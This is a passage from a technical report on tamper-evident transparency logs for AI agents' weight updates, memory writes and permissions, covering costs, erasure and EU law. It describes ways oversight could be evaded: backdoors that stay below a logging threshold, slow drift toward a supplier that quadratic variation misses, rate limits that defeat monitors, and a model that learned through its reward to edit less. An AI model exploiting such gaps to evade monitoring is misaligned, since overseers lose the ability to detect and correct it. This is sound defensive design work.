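| Perfectly hiding commitment | The text and the random number | An entry existed at that time | What remains is useless for recovering or recognising the data |

The guidelines are not entirely consistent about hashes. One passage lists keyed hashes among the better forms for recording data on a chain, but another advises against recording hashed personal data at all.

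"Perfectly hiding" has an exact meaning. A common scheme of this kind, the Pedersen commitment, computes

C = gᵐ × hʳ

Here g and h are fixed public values, m represents the item and r is random. For any other item there is some other r that gives the same C, so even unlimited computing power can't reveal which item the operator chose. But an operator who found that other r could falsely claim to have committed to the other item. Ordinary computers can't feasibly find it, but a large quantum computer could. A salted hash isn't perfectly hiding in this sense, but it should hold up better as evidence, so it seems the better choice for permissions that people may dispute years later, even though the EDPB's most favourable wording is about perfectly hiding commitments.

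Destroying a salt doesn't remove all personal data. The EDPB also counts a public key as personal data if it can identify someone, so the "granted by" line and the customer's signature have to go inside the commitment. The index is harder to handle because the operator uses one secret key to compute every customer's index and can't destroy that key for one person. If the operator computed the index from a phone number, anyone who later stole the key could test whether that phone number had ever been in the map. The operator could avoid this by using a random agent number and deleting the link between the agent number and the customer on request.

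WhatsApp logs an account's deletion by overwriting the stored data for each key version with a fixed marker, called a tombstone, and leaving the old hashes in the tree. The proofs still work, but nobody can check those hashes against the original data any more. When only older versions are due for removal, the app confirms that every version before a tombstone is also a tombstone, so the operator can't remove one recent version unnoticed.

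Malvai and colleagues also delete the old entries, since keeping a user's labels forever arguably conflicts with the right to be forgotten. Deletion is risky because an operator could delete the "stale" label for a revoked payment permission but keep the grant, which would make the permission look valid again. Their system, Parakeet, therefore marks entries for deletion in one epoch and deletes them in a later one. Auditors check that the entries are old enough, and owners have to check their records between marking and deletion.

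Erasure can also destroy evidence that the customer needs. A developer whose agent overspent might invent a deletion request to justify erasing the record. The log should accept a deletion only with the customer's signature, and the customer should first receive a copy of the grant and its salt. With that copy, the customer can still open the public commitment after the developer has erased its own records.

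A logged deletion covers only the record it names. Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted memory can survive in data derived from it, such as a summary, and neither a tombstone nor a destroyed salt would reveal that.

### Tiered access and the EU AI Act

With tiered access, the public sees the commitments and signed roots, each customer can open their own records, an auditor under contract opens a sample, and a regulator can ask for anything. If a regulator wants every payment permission that example-assistant has had, the developer hands over the grants and salts, and the regulator recomputes the commitments. Because the versions are numbered, the developer must also prove that no version exists after the last one it supplied. The regulator could not check a company's private records for completeness in this way.

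Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply and use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and authorities can request them. The Act doesn't require the logs to be public, append-only or signed, so a company could illegally alter them before handing them over, perhaps without detection.

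As of December 2026, these duties don't apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. High-risk systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. An agent that only sorts email and pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk even then. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but they require technical documentation that authorities can request, not a running log of changes.

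The GDPR, including its rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary, already applies to all of these records. A developer could try to satisfy both laws by keeping the contents and salts for six months and then destroying them, unless there is a dispute or another law requires keeping them longer. The commitments would stay public after that, but a regulator could confirm only that the entries had existed.

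## The cost of logging frequent updates

Salts, proofs and cosignatures each add a little work to an entry, so the total work of keeping a log depends mainly on how often the agent changes. A developer that replaces an agent's weights twice a year would hardly notice the extra work. But some models already change several times a day, and research prototypes change while people are using them.

### How often agents change

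The company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its Composer model on its users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, say that it can release a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version and turns their responses into rewards.
2. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
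3. It runs its own tests to check that the new version isn't worse.
4. If the results are good, it deploys the new version.

Cursor keeps the cycle short because training works best on conversations that the current version produced, and a slower cycle would leave it training on an older version's conversations. At full speed, Cursor could release almost five versions a day, or about 1,750 a year.

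Some of these updates teach the model unintended behaviour. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the training didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after its own monitoring showed that the model was editing less. An outsider who saw one log entry a week could not have told which of that week's roughly 34 versions started the decline in editing.

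*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains an adapter in the background on an agent's recent conversations and loads each new version into the running server. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, attackers tried to talk the agent out of following its instructions. The original model resisted 27.2% of the time, and the best version resisted 75.2% after training on 100 scenarios. A log of only the base weights would not have recorded this change, because the training altered only the adapter.

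Nobody seems to have published how often deployed agents write to memory or gain permissions. Shah and Kathrotia found that memory-write records in a test harness averaged 504 bytes and typically added 15 microseconds each, but they did not measure how many an agent produces in ordinary use. The calculations below therefore assume a million agents, each with 200 memory writes and two permission changes a day. A busy coding agent might write to memory far more often, and a calendar assistant far less.

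### Hashing the weights

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. If each parameter takes up four bytes, that is about 250 MB per second. This figure is pessimistic because it comes from the slowest method the paper mentions, which processes the file from start to finish without splitting the work.

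Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of one byte each. Hashing it at that speed takes

1,000 GB ÷ 0.25 GB per second = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

Hashing the file in 1 GB chunks lets many processor cores share the work. Gan and Ghodsi also wrote software that hashes models on a GPU, up to 269 times as fast as their baseline on an ordinary processor.

| What the developer hashes | Time | Share of a five-hour cycle |
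|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter model, one core | 67 minutes | 22% |
| The same model, 50 cores | 80 seconds | 0.4% |
| The same model, GPU at the best reported speed-up | 15 seconds | 0.1% |
| 100 MB adapter, one core | 0.4 seconds | 0.002% |

Hashing would not prevent Cursor from logging every version it releases. It takes much time only if a developer hashes the weights after every training step. Donaghy and colleagues did this for OPEN-1B, and their six machines would spend about 65 minutes of every five hours on hashing. Hashing only the version that goes live would take 6 seconds. Customers never use the versions in between, so a log of deployed changes can omit them, although an auditor who wants to replay the training still needs some of them.

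### Entries for a million agents

Memory produces far more entries than weights do:

1,000,000 agents × 200 writes = 200 million entries a day, or about 2,300 a second

200 million × 32 bytes = 6.4 GB of leaf hashes a day

Permission changes add only 23 entries a second.

For comparison, transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT* reports a load of roughly 300 submissions a second on existing certificate logs. Log software can handle much more. transparency-dev's *Tessera Storage Performance* gives test results for Tessera, an open-source library for building tiled logs.

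| Where the log runs | Entries per second |
|---|---|
| Free cloud machine that also runs the database | About 300 |
| Free cloud machine that stores the log as files | More than 1,500 |
| Machine with a pair of hard disks | About 2,900, or 1,600 if it filters out duplicates |
| Machine with fast solid-state drives | About 10,000, with the duplicate filter on |

A certificate log needs the duplicate filter because many parties can submit the same certificate. A developer that accepts entries only from its own software can omit the filter, so two hard disks would be just enough for a million agents' memories. In transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here*, IPng Networks reports reaching 18,000 entries a second.

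Running costs are low too. In *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*, Valsorda says his firm, Geomys, runs a certificate log on one server for $10,000 a year, including hardware, hosting and bandwidth. In *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, McPherrin (2025) expects Let's Encrypt's new static logs to cost more than that but far less than its old logs.

Estimates differ on how much the new log design saves. The old logs held 7 to 10 TB of data for every six months of certificates, and Aas put their yearly cloud bill at nearly a million dollars. *Static Certificate Transparency*, by MerkleMap, a certificate search service that refuses to support the new design, calculates that storing 20 TB in an Amazon database costs $27,600 a year and that the whole system should cost no more than $200,000. The disagreement hardly matters for an agent log. With a million agents, even a million dollars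 a year would be one dollar per agent, and Valsorda's figure would be one cent.

But a memory log would outgrow those certificate logs. The largest six-month certificate log so far has 1.93 billion entries, according to Valsorda, and a million agents would produce that many in ten days. After a year, the leaf hashes would take up 2.3 TB, and the private records behind them, at 504 bytes each, would take up about 37 TB. Storing those records would cost about $4,200 a month at the database price MerkleMap quotes.

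Screenshots take up more storage. An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen may need to keep the screenshot each memory was based on, because nobody can retrieve it later. If every write included a half-megabyte screenshot, the million agents would add 100 TB a day.

The operator also can't protect the log with ordinary backups. Valsorda warns that restoring one would return the log to an earlier state, without entries the operator has already promised to include. The operator has to store each entry safely before acknowledging it.

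### Waiting for witnesses

A server should have an inclusion proof, a signed tree head and enough cosignatures before it loads a new adapter. Valsorda's *Modern Transparency Logs* calls this bundle a "spicy signature". Anyone can check the bundle offline, but the server has to wait for it.

The log causes the first delay because static logs add submissions in batches. *The Sunlight CT log* describes a design that adds a batch once a second. In Tessera's tests, entries took between 0.6 and 6 seconds on average to appear in the tree.

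Witnesses add more delay. *Witnessing for high-traffic log* (Blauzvern, Dahlberg and Valsorda, 2024), a mailing list thread, discusses this problem. Sigstore's log added entries one at a time, so its tree head changed too often for two witnesses to be likely to sign the same one. Sigstore worked around this by publishing a separate "stable" head every five minutes. Hayden Blauzvern, who was working on witnessing for Sigstore, wanted cosignatures within about a second, because existing software might time out if it had to wait ten. Rasmus Dahlberg replied that Sigsum planned to collect them for 5 to 10 seconds, since a witness that is online should respond within that time.

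Dahlberg also described a faster method, in which the log publishes a head as soon as the minimum number of witnesses have signed it, for example 3 out of 10. But a quorum that small gives no protection against a split view. If readers require 7 of 10, the log has to wait for the seventh-fastest witness.

How much a ten-second wait matters depends on what is changing:

- A model that changes every five hours can keep running its old version during the wait, which takes up less than 0.1% of the cycle.
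- If an adapter changes every minute, each version goes live ten seconds late, and the agent spends a sixth of its time on a version that the developer has already replaced.
- An agent that stopped after each of 200 memory writes would lose 33 minutes a day.

An agent should keep working after it saves a memory and collect the proof later, before the next session loads that memory. A new permission to spend money should take effect only after its proof arrives, even if that takes ten seconds. The gateway should apply a revocation immediately and log it afterwards, because a delay would give anyone misusing the permission more time.

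### Larger signatures

Post-quantum signatures make the bundle much bigger. Under *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, an Ed25519 signature takes up 64 bytes and an ML-DSA-44 signature 2,420, and each comes with an 8-byte timestamp. For five witnesses the totals are

5 × (64 + 8) = 360 bytes

5 × (2,420 + 8) = 12,140 bytes

After a year, the log for the million agents would have 73 billion entries, and an inclusion proof would need 37 hashes, or 1,184 bytes. The post-quantum signatures would be ten times as large as the proof they accompany. If the log sent a separate bundle for every memory write, it would send 2.7 TB a day.

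All the entries added in the same second share one tree head, so storing cosignatures separately for each entry would mostly repeat the same data. The log needs to store only 86,400 sets of cosignatures a day, or about 1 GB. Agents can also fetch one recent head and use it to check many entries.

Signatures inside the entries are a bigger problem because entries can't share them. If each agent signed every memory seal with ML-DSA-44, a post-quantum scheme, the signatures alone would take up 484 GB a day, compared with 12.8 GB for Ed25519. Signing one batch per agent per hour would reduce the ML-DSA-44 total to 58 GB a day.

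### Ways to economise

Hourly batches also reduce the number of entries. The agent's software builds a small tree from the hour's memory writes and submits only its root:

1,000,000 agents × 24 batches = 24 million entries a day, or about 280 a second

Hourly batching puts roughly the same load on the log as today's certificate logs carry. It also delays logging by up to an hour, during which an intruder who controls the agent's software can alter the batch before anyone outside has a copy of its root. That delay may be acceptable for a note about someone's preferred airline, but a supplier's account number should get its own entry immediately.

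A developer could go further by keeping a permanent tree for each agent and publishing one root over all of them. If it published a root every ten seconds, the public log would grow by 8,640 entries a day, however much the agents wrote. Proofs would still need 37 hashes, with 17 for an agent's own tree, which would have 73,000 entries after a year, and 20 for the tree over a million agents. But outsiders could no longer read the entries or confirm that nobody had removed any from an agent's tree. Each owner would have to check their own tree, or an auditor would have to verify proofs on the scale that Cloudflare does for WhatsApp.

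Logging differences saves hashing instead of entries. Gan and Ghodsi's software can use a "lattice hash", which turns each block of a file into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. When one block changes, the software subtracts the old block's list and adds the new one:

new hash = old hash − h(old block) + h(new block)

The calculation discards any digits that overflow. Each block's list depends on the block's position, so swapping two blocks changes the result. For the trillion-parameter model in 1 GB blocks, updating the result after one block changes would take about 4 seconds on one core instead of 67 minutes. A Merkle tree over the blocks gives a similar saving. Neither method helps with Composer, because its training adjusts all the weights.

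The software rehashes only the blocks it treats as changed, so if an intruder alters another block, the hash stays the same until somebody hashes the whole file. Gan and Ghodsi recommend checking a model before every use, and mention an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance.

Changing the weights less often would save more than any of these methods. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared agents that reuse records of past attempts with agents that also update an adapter. With fixed weights, reusing past attempts raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates raised it only to 51.6%. But in the CLaaS experiment, past examples didn't help and weight updates nearly tripled the success rate. A developer would have to test agents on its own tasks to know how much the success rate would drop without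 weight updates.

### Logging only large changes

Nagaraj considers it impractical to log every update and proposes an entry only when behaviour has moved far enough. Let Δₜ be the running total of KL divergence up to update *t*. If the last entry came at update *u*, the next one comes at the first update for which

Δₜ − Δᵤ > ε

The threshold ε is for the validator to choose. A model that never changes produces no entries, and one that changes quickly produces many.

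Measuring how much an update changes the model's outputs, to decide whether to log it, takes more computation than logging it, unless the developer runs those tests anyway. A log entry takes up a few hundred bytes and hashing an adapter takes less than a second, but measuring the change means running the model on every reference input after every update.

Under this scheme, the log also no longer records every change. An update that adds a backdoor without affecting the reference answers contributes nothing to Δₜ, so it never triggers an entry. A large update split into many small ones may not trigger one either. Nagaraj's chain of hashes offers partial protection, because the hash in the next entry depends on all the versions the log skipped, and an auditor could ask to see them. But outsiders can't hold the developer to those versions until that entry appears, which never happens if the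 total stays below ε.

A threshold would be more useful for choosing which logged versions to test first.

| Method | Public entries for a million agents' memories, or effect on weights | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Every write | 2,300 a second | Nothing, though timing can reveal private habits |
| Hourly batch per agent | 280 a second | Up to an hour before outsiders can detect a change |
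| One root over all agents' trees | One every ten seconds | Public reading of the entries |
| Differences | Same number of entries, less hashing | Detection of changes in blocks that the software skips |
| Threshold on behaviour | Fewer entries for weights, more testing | Every change too small or too well hidden to cross the threshold |

### Weights that change with every input

The extreme case is an agent that updates its weights after every input. Mirtaheri and colleagues describe test-time training, in which a model learns from the input it is about to answer. Most of these methods adapt to one task and then reset, but some keep updating over a stream of inputs.

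If each of the million agents received 1,000 inputs a day and updated a 100 MB adapter after each input, the log would receive about 11,600 entries a second. That is slightly more than Tessera handled on fast drives but less than IPng Networks reported. Hashing the adapters would take about 4,600 processor cores. Training them would probably take far more computing power, since the CLaaS prototype used a whole GPU to train one adapter.

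Keeping every adapter would take 100 petabytes of new storage a day, so the developer would have to delete nearly all of them. The log would then consist mostly of hashes of deleted files, and an auditor who suspected a problem with one of those files could not examine it.

The alternative is to log what produced each state instead of the state itself. If U is the training rule, xₜ the input and zₜ everything else that affects the update, then

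Wₜ = U(Wₜ₋₁, xₜ, zₜ)

Anyone who has the starting weights W₀, the update rule U, and the complete list of inputs can recompute any later state. The public log must contain the hash of W₀, the hash of the code for U, and a salted commitment to each input or batch of inputs.

CLaaS shows how much zₜ can include. Its training runs alongside the agent's conversations and draws examples at random from a store of recent examples. Each example stays in the store for a limited number of updates, up to 50 in the tests. Two runs with identical conversations could therefore produce different weights if one computer was slightly slower. To make a run repeatable, the developer would have to record when each example entered and left the store, every random draw, every reward, and when the server switched to each new adapter. The developer would also have to use repeatable arithmetic, which is slower.

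Detecting a violation takes longer when the log records inputs instead of a hash of every state. Comparing hashes reveals within a second that a server has loaded the wrong adapter, but if only inputs are logged, a developer's departure from the rule goes undetected until somebody replays the training. Saving one adapter per agent per day would limit a replay to 1,000 updates but would still take up 100 TB a day. Since the inputs are private, only the customer or a trusted auditor could do the replay.

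Nagaraj suggests a much shorter record for weights that change almost continuously. It is a single running number called the quadratic variation, which adds up the squares of the weight changes over ever smaller steps. The number rises while random noise from the training data moves the weights, so it can show that a model is still learning. But it almost ignores a steady push in one direction. If the weights move a distance *D* in *n* equal steps, the sum of squares is

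*n* × (*D*/*n*)² = *D*²/*n*

which approaches zero as the steps get smaller. A developer who slowly trained an agent to favour one supplier would barely affect the total.

### Which cost becomes unaffordable first

For a shared model like Composer, testing every version would cost outsiders far more than logging would cost the developer. Detecting a three-point drop in one test score takes about 2,900 questions per version, or some 14,000 questions a day at almost five versions a day. If each question cost one cent, testing this one skill would cost about $51,000 a year, five times the cost of Valsorda's entire log.

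Rate limits could make it impossible for a monitor to test every version, whatever its budget. If the limit were 400 questions a day, the developer could release 35 more versions before the monitor finished testing one.

With a complete log, the monitor could run fewer tests. It could test one version a week, and if the score has dropped since the previous week, test the version halfway between the two. It would then repeat this on whichever half contains the drop. For 35 versions, about six more tests would find the one responsible, provided that a single update caused the drop. But the developer would have to keep the old versions available for testing, and the monitor would need a higher limit than 400 questions a day to finish in reasonable time.

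For memory updates, the main constraint is the customer's attention. A customer who spent five seconds on each of 200 new memories a day would need about 17 minutes, and few people would keep that up for long. The customer's app would have to pick out the few memories that could affect a payment or a permission. Reviewing two permission changes a day would take ten seconds, so permissions are the only part of the log that most customers could realistically review in full.
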